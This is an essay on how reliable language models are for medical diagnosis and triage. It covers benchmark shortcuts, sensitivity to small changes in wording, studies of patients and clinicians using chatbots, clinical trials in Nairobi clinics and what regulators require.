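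"Indifferent to truth" can mean that a system has no attitude towards truth, or that its outputs don't vary with the truth. A thermometer is indifferent only in the first sense. Hicks and his colleagues show at most that language models are indifferent in that sense, and they accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. Landes goes too far when he says that we can infer nothing about a friend's sleep from a figure the friend made up. If 95 in 100 of the friend's made-up figures had turned out correct, we would have good reason to believe the next one.

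### Two systems with nearly the same score

That wish is reasonable, because a record shows that a system was right under past conditions and a doctor needs to know about the next patient. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. System A gives the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, typical or atypical. System B is right in 97% of typical cases and 30% of atypical ones. If q is the share of atypical cases, B's accuracy is:

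accuracy of B = 97% × (1 − q) + 30% × q

| Share of atypical cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the test) | 95% | 95.7% |
| 3% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 95% | 90.3% |
| 20% (the clinic) | 95% | 83.6% |

A hospital that chose by test score would choose B. In a test of 1,000 cases, we would expect B to get only about seven more right than A, a gap that chance could easily produce. But among 1,000 patients at the clinic, A would be wrong about 50 and B about 164, with 140 of B's errors falling on the 200 atypical patients. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems. The example shows why such a duty has to specify which patients the accuracy figure covers.

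Real systems have this problem too. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Calling a system "right most of the time" therefore has no definite meaning unless we also say where it is used.

Knowing how a system works inside helps researchers choose what to test. Clinics differ from tests in patients' ages, languages, equipment and countless other ways, and nobody can test them all. Suppose researchers found that B relies on a shortcut, such as picking the common illness whose usual description shares the most words with the patient's. They could predict that B would fail on unusual cases before the clinic sent it any. If they wrote 100 such cases, they would expect A to get about 95 right and B about 30. Those results would show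 B's weakness without any theory of how B works, but the researchers would have known which cases to write because they had found the shortcut.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from hospital records that patients with pneumonia were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of the records, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to send such patients home, they would have removed the treatment that made it true. The researchers could spot the danger because the program's rules were simple enough to read. The danger did not depend on whether the program's "asthma" referred to asthma, and the error is easiest to describe if we assume that it did.

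Conditions can also change without any change in the words. A healthy student and a woman in late pregnancy may both ask, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Floridi and colleagues give a condition for a safe answer to an ambiguous prompt. If h′ ranges over all the situations in which someone might type it, then:

P_AI(h) ⊆ ⋂ P_human(h′)

The answer may contain only what reliable sources would support in all of those situations. A plain "yes" fails because doctors advise against ibuprofen in late pregnancy, but an answer that names the exceptions can pass. Floridi and colleagues deny that models ground words at all, but think that curated data, tools and verification can help models answer more questions soundly.

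### Which findings about meaning bear on reliability

To see whether a disputed property affects reliability, we can imagine two systems that differ only in that property and ask whether they would ever give a patient different answers. A model trained on the ants' lucky tracks would give the same answers as one trained on identical text written by people, so whether words inherit reference from their history is no evidence about how reliable a finished model is. The same is true of good will and of whether an output counts as an assertion. What the writers knew does matter, since a model trained on careful case reports will probably do better than one trained on rumours, but that is a difference in the quality of the texts.

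Acquaintance with colours or textures matters only for tasks such as judging whether skin is clammy. Much of the experimental work bears on reliability more widely, although many of the researchers wanted to learn about meaning. Whether the Manhattan models still gave valid directions after detours depended on the routes they had trained on. Some models answered questions about pictors that nobody had attached. In both cases researchers learned what the answers depended on, and so where errors were likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière's question about what training selected also bears on reliability. If raters rewarded whatever sounded plausible, we have reason to expect errors wherever the plausible answer is false, whether or not teleosemantics is the right theory of content.

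Intentions are a borderline case. Suppose a model writes "MS" in a summary and a nurse asks it which drug that stands for. Her question is worth asking if the internal state for magnesium sulfate that led the model to write "MS" also produces its reply, but not if the reply is a fresh guess. Some philosophers would call such a state an intention and others would not. Without taking sides, a hospital could get useful evidence by asking the model the same question about several hundred old notes and checking its answers against pharmacy records of which drug each patient received.

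## Whether correct medical answers survive small changes to the question

People who argue for relying on language models in medicine most often cite exam scores. Each question in MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, describes a patient and offers several answers. Some models from early 2025 already answered more than 90% of a sample correctly. Such tests have since become too easy to tell the best models apart. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical tests for AI, rejected three tests of medical knowledge in November 2026 because the three best models on each had all scored at least 85 out of 100.

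A high score shows that a model can pick the right option, but not how it does so. Take an invented question:

> A 20-year-old student has noticed that the whites of his eyes turn slightly yellow when he skips meals. He feels well. His bilirubin is slightly raised, with all of the excess in the form that the liver has yet to process. His liver enzymes and blood count are normal. What is the best next step?
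>
> A. Liver biopsy
> B. A scan of the bile ducts
> C. Reassurance
> D. Steroid tablets

The answer is C. The student very probably has Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited trait that slows the liver's processing of bilirubin, especially during a fast. A model could work this out, or it could have learned that examiners who describe a healthy young person with slight jaundice usually want "reassurance". MedQA is public, so the answer to a real MedQA question may also have been in the model's training data. The model gets the same mark in each case, but a patient whose illness doesn't resemble a typical exam question needs a model that can work out the diagnosis.

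Examiners also supply information that a doctor may have to gather. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that a doctor at a first visit may have no history or test results, and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In a real visit, the student might not have mentioned skipping meals unless asked.

### "None of the other answers"

One way to test for shortcuts is to change a question without changing the medicine it tests. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the student's case, only option C would change. Anyone who recognises Gilbert's syndrome could still reject the biopsy, the scan and the steroids.

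A clinician checked that the new option really was correct, which left 68 questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave both versions to six models and told them to reason step by step:

| Model | Right, original (of 68) | Right, altered (of 68) | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
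| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The loss of lucky guesses explains little of this drop. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, Gemini's original score of 92.6% implies that it knew about 90% of the answers and got about 2.5 points from lucky guesses, but its score fell by 34 points.

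The unfamiliar format could explain more of the drop in scores. A model can answer the original question by finding the best option, but to answer the altered one it has to be sure that every other option is wrong. A medical student might know that reassurance is better than a scan and still choose the scan once reassurance is no longer an option, since doctors sometimes order scans to be safe. Guides to writing medical examinations advise against "none of the above" partly for this reason. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell how many marks people would have lost.

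A fall in accuracy may also reveal a gap in knowledge that the original question didn't expose. Someone who doesn't know why a biopsy would be wrong for the student knows less about Gilbert's syndrome than his first answer suggested. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the answer options. If a model then recommends reassurance, but picks the scan from the altered list, the format probably caused the error. If it recommends a scan with or without the list, it probably got the original question right only because it recognised the word "reassurance" among the options.

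The altered question is harder, so a model that truly reasons could still do worse on it, although Bedi and colleagues say it should do equally well on both versions. Comparing the six models is more informative, because the change was the same for all of them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, trained to reason at length before answering, lost 6 and 11 correct answers, while the others lost between 18 and 26. The leading models of late 2026 also reason at length, so this weakness has probably shrunk, but we can't tell by how much from early 2025 results.

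### The same complaint in other words

Patients word their questions differently from examiners. In *The Medium is the Message*, presented in June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues collected 61 cancer patient summaries with patient questions, both written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers made nine changes to each text. Some affected only its layout or spelling, such as extra spaces, typing errors or capital letters. Others made the tone more hesitant or more dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender.

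Four models answered each version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home. A model can change its advice when it receives the same message twice, so they subtracted the changes that occurred on repeated runs of the original. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice about managing at home changed | Model wrongly moved towards managing at home |
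|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The advice's overall accuracy didn't change, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the shift towards too little care. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. In a separate test on 1,333 cases, mostly from examinations, the changes to gender, spelling and layout lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by about seven points on average.

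The models seem to have relied partly on features of the text that should make no difference to the advice. Unfamiliar formatting doesn't explain these results well, because the web is full of typing errors and lowercase messages. Missing medical knowledge doesn't explain them well either, since the models had often given the same patient better advice when the question was written more tidily.

That conclusion is safest for changes to spelling and layout, which the researchers made by fixed rules. They used the smallest Llama model to change the messages' tone or gender, and such rewrites can easily alter a symptom. If "slightly yellow" becomes "horribly yellow", a doctor might reasonably give different advice. Gender can matter too, even though the researchers left out conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. In one of their sample posts, a 55-year-old woman with a fluttering heart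 asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. A widely used score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation adds a point for being female, although European guidelines dropped that point in 2024. The researchers also used the same small Llama model to classify what each answer advised.

Gourabathina and colleagues had clinicians' answers to many of the original messages but not to the altered ones. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians with models on changes of this kind. The models were more sensitive to changes in gender and style, while the clinicians were more sensitive to changes in format, such as a summary written by a model.

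GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often current models make such mistakes. But a hospital could run the same test on any model it is considering.

### Shuffled options and missing pictures

In their September 2025 study of medical picture questions, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research also shuffled the answer options for the 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) questions that require the picture. After shuffling, GPT-5's score fell from 38% to 32% without the picture but rose from 66% to 71% with it. Of the five models tested, only o4-mini did worse on shuffled questions with the picture, falling from 59% to 55%. Gu and colleagues say in their summary that leading systems change their answers under trivial changes to the prompt, but shuffling the options had little effect on most scores when the picture was included.

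Another test replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, which should make a question easier. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy with the picture rose from 66% to 91%. Without the picture, it fell from 38% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

GPT-5's advantage without the picture must therefore have come partly from the original set of options. It may have remembered the published question, or it may have guessed from the wording of the options, as some students do. Examiners tend to build wrong answers by varying the right one, so the best guess is the option that shares something with each of the others. If the options are "melanoma of the iris", "benign mole of the iris" and "melanoma of the choroid", that is "melanoma of the iris". Neither shortcut works when the wrong options come from other questions, or when a patient arrives without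 a list of options.

How far the score falls also depends on the test. Removing the pictures lowered GPT-5's score from 81% to 68% on 743 questions from the *NEJM*, but only from 87% to 83% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal. Clinicians judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so the small fall there isn't evidence that GPT-5 took a shortcut.

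GPT-4o scored 3% on the 175 questions without their pictures, mainly because it often refused to answer. Each refusal counted as an error, although refusing was the safest response, so training a model to do well on this test would teach it to guess.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy on questions that included pictures. When a model had misread a picture, its reasoning often built on the mistake. The advantage that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had on written questions may therefore not extend to those questions.

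### Unpublished cases and emergency patients

If models only recognised familiar questions, they should do badly on cases that nobody has published. The strongest evidence that they do more than this comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). The study tested OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024, mostly an early version called o1-preview.

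For 143 difficult cases from the *NEJM*, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78% of the time. The rate was 79.8% (87 of 109) for cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% (25 of 34) for later ones. With so few later cases, the difference could easily be chance, but a real drop of 20 points would also be compatible with the data. Memorisation may have helped, but it can't explain most of the success, since the model still listed the right diagnosis for nearly three-quarters of the later cases.

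The researchers also used six cases kept unpublished so that nobody can memorise the answers. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors who could use ordinary reference sources. With only six cases, the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The most realistic test used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two experienced doctors each read the text available at three stages and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who could hardly ever tell which lists came from a model, graded them. The table gives the number of patients for whom a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close:

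| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72%) | 47 (62%) | 40 (53%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

These records came straight from the hospital's system, with no answer options and no editing for an exam. o1 did better than both doctors at every stage, including arrival, when there was least information. A model that relied entirely on how examiners tend to write questions should have done worse than the doctors, so o1 can't have been as fragile as the 2025 studies might suggest, at least in this hospital.

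The records did contain other people's observations. Staff had already looked at the patient, felt the skin and decided which words applied, so they supplied the referential competence and the test measured only inferential competence. Brodeur and colleagues stress that both sides worked only from text. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey adds that the task was to offer a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study doesn't show which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among people with unusual symptoms, it could share the weakness of the invented System B, whose high average hid its failures on atypical cases.

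The model's advantage also varied between tasks. On a set of teaching cases, it named a median of 92% of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than the doctors named. Its largest lead was on five cases about treatment, where it scored 89% and doctors with ordinary resources scored 34%. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap isn't clear evidence that the model is better than doctors. One reason is that a marking scheme that gives points for each correct item favours longer lists, and a busy doctor may leave out what seems obvious.

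Microsoft's MAI-DxO partly addresses the complaint that tests give models all the facts, because it works through a case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). It was right on about 83% of 304 difficult *NEJM* cases, compared with about 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The cases were rare and puzzling and the doctors were generalists, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

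MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient kept falling, had weak legs, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. M3 Global Research mentions another 2026 study in which models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. Doctors make this mistake too, and the scurvy case suggests that changing the procedure can sometimes correct it without changing the model.

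A correct diagnosis can also involve unnecessary tests. Another of MAI-DxO's five doctors monitors costs, and *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) gives a reason to include this role. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

### Answers without options

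HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of multiple-choice questions, and doctors wrote a marking scheme for each conversation. If the student with yellow eyes asked what to do, a scheme might award five points for explaining that his condition is probably harmless and five for asking about pain or dark urine, and deduct eight for recommending a biopsy. An answer that gave only the explanation would score 5 out of 10.

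Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers on HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, and that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors' own answers. According to OpenAI, scores rose quickly, from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning. By November 2026, *InclusionMed* had dropped HealthBench because eight models of very different strength got similar scores.

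In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder version, HealthBench Professional, with 525 questions from clinicians. About a third came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for the same model outside that product, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI designed the test and sells the product that scored highest, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* (2026) also warns about. However, the test adjusts scores for length, which reduces the advantage of long lists.

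The InclusionMed researchers, who are independent of OpenAI, ran this test on models from late 2026. The ten best models in their overall ranking had a median score of 69 for communicating with patients, 56 for clinical decisions, 49 for safety and ethics, and 47 for medical calculations. Scores for safety and ethics ranged from 21 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model still matters a great deal. The test contains a disproportionate number of hard questions, so these scores aren't comparable with exam marks.

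The same ten models also worked through 100 cases in a simulated hospital record system, where they had to find information, make decisions, enter orders and write notes. They failed only 14% of the individual checks, but they failed half the cases, because each case had nearly seven checks on average and the model had to pass all of them. A model can pass most individual checks and still be unable to complete clinical work reliably.

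Seven of the ten models did worst at gathering and clarifying information, one of eight kinds of marking criteria on HealthBench Professional. Exam questions hardly test this skill because they already include the relevant details, such as the student's meals.

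## What happens when patients and clinicians rely on the models

A patient using a chatbot has to guess which details matter, whereas the writer of an exam question already knows. The patient then has to decide what to do with the reply. Clinicians usually describe a case better, but they may ignore a model's good advice or follow its bad advice. High scores on written cases therefore don't show that using a model improves care.

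### What patients leave out and what they overlook

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in written scenarios. Each person said what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

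Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models identified the medical problem about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The models chose the right level of urgency only 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and the right urgency in less than 45%. The control group did at least as well on urgency and better on conditions.

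The models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below 95%. Much of this loss probably occurred because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The rest of the loss came after the model replied, when users often didn't choose a relevant condition that it had listed.

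A small difference in wording could matter a great deal. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), two users described the same life-threatening condition, and the chatbot told the one who was less explicit to take aspirin and stay at home.

The models date from 2024. Newer ones may reduce the first kind of loss by asking better questions, but it is less clear that they would reduce the second. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, and it did much better than real people, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed the problem.

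Some people act on health advice from chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information online. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 30 had followed the advice and only 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than those for search engines and health websites.

### A fifth of answers "highly problematic"

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study of medical chatbot answers in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. By this standard, 30% of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots refused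 to answer only twice. Newspapers reported the 20% figure in April 2026.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have exaggerated the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary questions get dangerous answers. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. For comparison, researchers led by a team at Penn State found in 2026 that chatbots were nearly 76% accurate on everyday health questions.

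Nobody had left out a patient's symptoms here, so the errors came from what the chatbots had learned or from how readily they went along with a leading question. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The researchers explain the errors more generally, saying that chatbots predict likely word sequences and don't weigh evidence. But chatbots predict words in the same way on every topic, so something else must explain the difference between topics, perhaps the quality of what people write about each.

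### How urgently to see a doctor

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently patients need care. Doctors wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health gave 960 answers, each with one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

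ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%). Those answers covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such errors in 128 answers.

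Comparing a model's answers with and without test results helps show where it goes wrong. When ChatGPT Health was given a negative strep test for a young man with a sore throat, it always recommended staying at home. Without the test, it advised him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. The doctors thought this was more cautious than necessary, but the model could not examine his throat or take a swab.

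Missing measurements don't explain ChatGPT Health's errors on emergencies. It had the relevant facts and could identify what they might mean, but gave them too little weight. For ketoacidosis, it rated the urgency correctly every time when given only symptoms. When it also had blood results, it underrated the urgency in 5 of 16 answers, interpreting the results as signs of a mild case. For asthma, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing to breathe out enough of it, but concluded that he didn't need emergency care because he was still speaking in full sentences.

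ChatGPT Health also responded to facts that should have made no difference. When a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, it displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 answers. When the message also included normal blood results, the banner never appeared.

### A letter or a conversation

The 52% depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Their prompt demanded one of four letters, told the model to use only the information given, and forbade it to ask anything. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used both the original wording and a version closer to how patients write, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary reply. The table shows how often the models' answers to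 the four emergency cases counted as not urgent enough:

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The prose answers scored worst, but every one counted as an error was only one level of urgency too low. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no blood results to check his glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scoring classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 prose answers considered 20 safe, and doubted that the asthma case was clearly an emergency.

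The format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended it in all 25 attempts when it could answer in prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that 52% is a poor estimate of how often such systems would fail in use, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that it is safe.

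Newer models still underrate some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Users also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that confidence was rated high for about 96% of answers overall, including all 23 missed emergencies that had a rating.

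### A patient known only through a description

In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading or whether the tightness in the patient's chest came back. This is a practical grounding problem. The model may have learned everything textbooks say about glucose, and its word "glucose" may refer to glucose whichever theory of reference is correct, but its only connection to the glucose in this patient's blood is what he types.

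Nobody doubts that a nurse on a telephone helpline knows what "glucose" means, but she can't examine the patient either, so she asks questions and sends him to someone who can. She can hear him, though, and may notice that he is too breathless to finish a sentence. A chatbot that receives only text would have to ask about his breathing, and he might not think it is unusual.

The description can also include other people's opinions. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health changed its advice 13% of the time when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Most of the changes stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. A model that can't examine the patient has little other evidence to weigh against a relative's reassurance, though it could ask what the relative had seen.

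More medical knowledge would help a model ask the right questions, but some answers require a measurement or an examination. Photographs and connected devices can provide some of that information, with the limits that the oximeter on Mrs Khan's finger illustrated, and a clinician in the room can provide more.

### A second reader in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Michigan Public (2026) describes how one of them, Njeri, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect. She said she would ordinarily have missed it, and credited an AI tool that checks her work. The tool could read her notes, but a person still had to listen to the infant's chest. A specialist confirmed the defect.

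The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o and reviews a clinician's notes as she types, but she makes every decision. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to read, and a red alert marks advice she must acknowledge before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Doctors read the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other, a difference that could easily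 be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

The doctors judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Errors in recording the patient's history and examination fell most, by 32%. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care.

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure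 by 23%, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range is from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial again found better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions may prevent few failures within two weeks. The researchers found no harm caused by the tool, but they estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

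### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In the Penda trial, the most common fault in clinicians' responses to the tool was not acting on good advice, or acting on only part of it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Only 82 alerts weren't rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice.

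Korom and colleagues had anticipated this. In the first month of their study, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious concerns unresolved as clinicians who never received the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool and told each one how they compared with the others. After that, they left fewer serious concerns unresolved.

Doctors in wealthier countries have also failed to benefit from a model that scored higher than they did. In a 2024 US trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a later trial by the same group, 92 doctors worked through cases about treatment and other decisions after diagnosis,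 and access to GPT-4 raised scores by about 6.5 points. A model can therefore help doctors, but we can't work out how much from their separate scores.

Other experiments have tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) trained 44 doctors in Pakistan to use AI, then gave them ChatGPT's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. In a 2023 German study of breast X-rays, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the AI's was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. That study didn't involve a language model, but it suggests that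 experience only partly protects against wrong advice.

These errors need different remedies. A hospital can encourage clinicians to take alerts more seriously, as Penda did, but this will do harm if the alerts are often wrong. It could also ask clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they read the model's, so that a wrong suggestion is less likely to influence them.

### What regulators ask for

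In the United States and the European Union, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it for. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, but a general chatbot with a disclaimer may not.

The US Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence that a medical device is reasonably safe and effective. Manufacturers of most AI devices have met this standard by showing that their device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

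The European Union requires clinical evidence for medical devices. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems, including many medical ones, to be appropriately accurate and to allow human oversight. The Act's requirement of understanding applies to the people who oversee a system, who must be able to understand its capacities and limits and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

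The World Health Organization advises governments but doesn't approve products. Its 2024 guidance on models that handle text, images and other data recommends designing them for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need. It also recommends independent audits of widely used models after release.

The FDA, the EU and the WHO ask for evidence of performance and for human review, and to varying degrees for explanation. None of them requires a developer to show that a system understands medicine or that its words refer to anything. The studies above suggest that the evidence should also cover people using the system. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models scored 95% at identifying conditions on their own, but people using them scored less than 35%. The studies also suggest that regulators should test whether human review works.

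Consumer chatbots are the hardest case because millions of people use them to decide whether to see a doctor, regardless of any disclaimer. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products may need safety testing before release, as medical devices do, and that developers should at least have to show outside researchers that their products handle emergencies safely.
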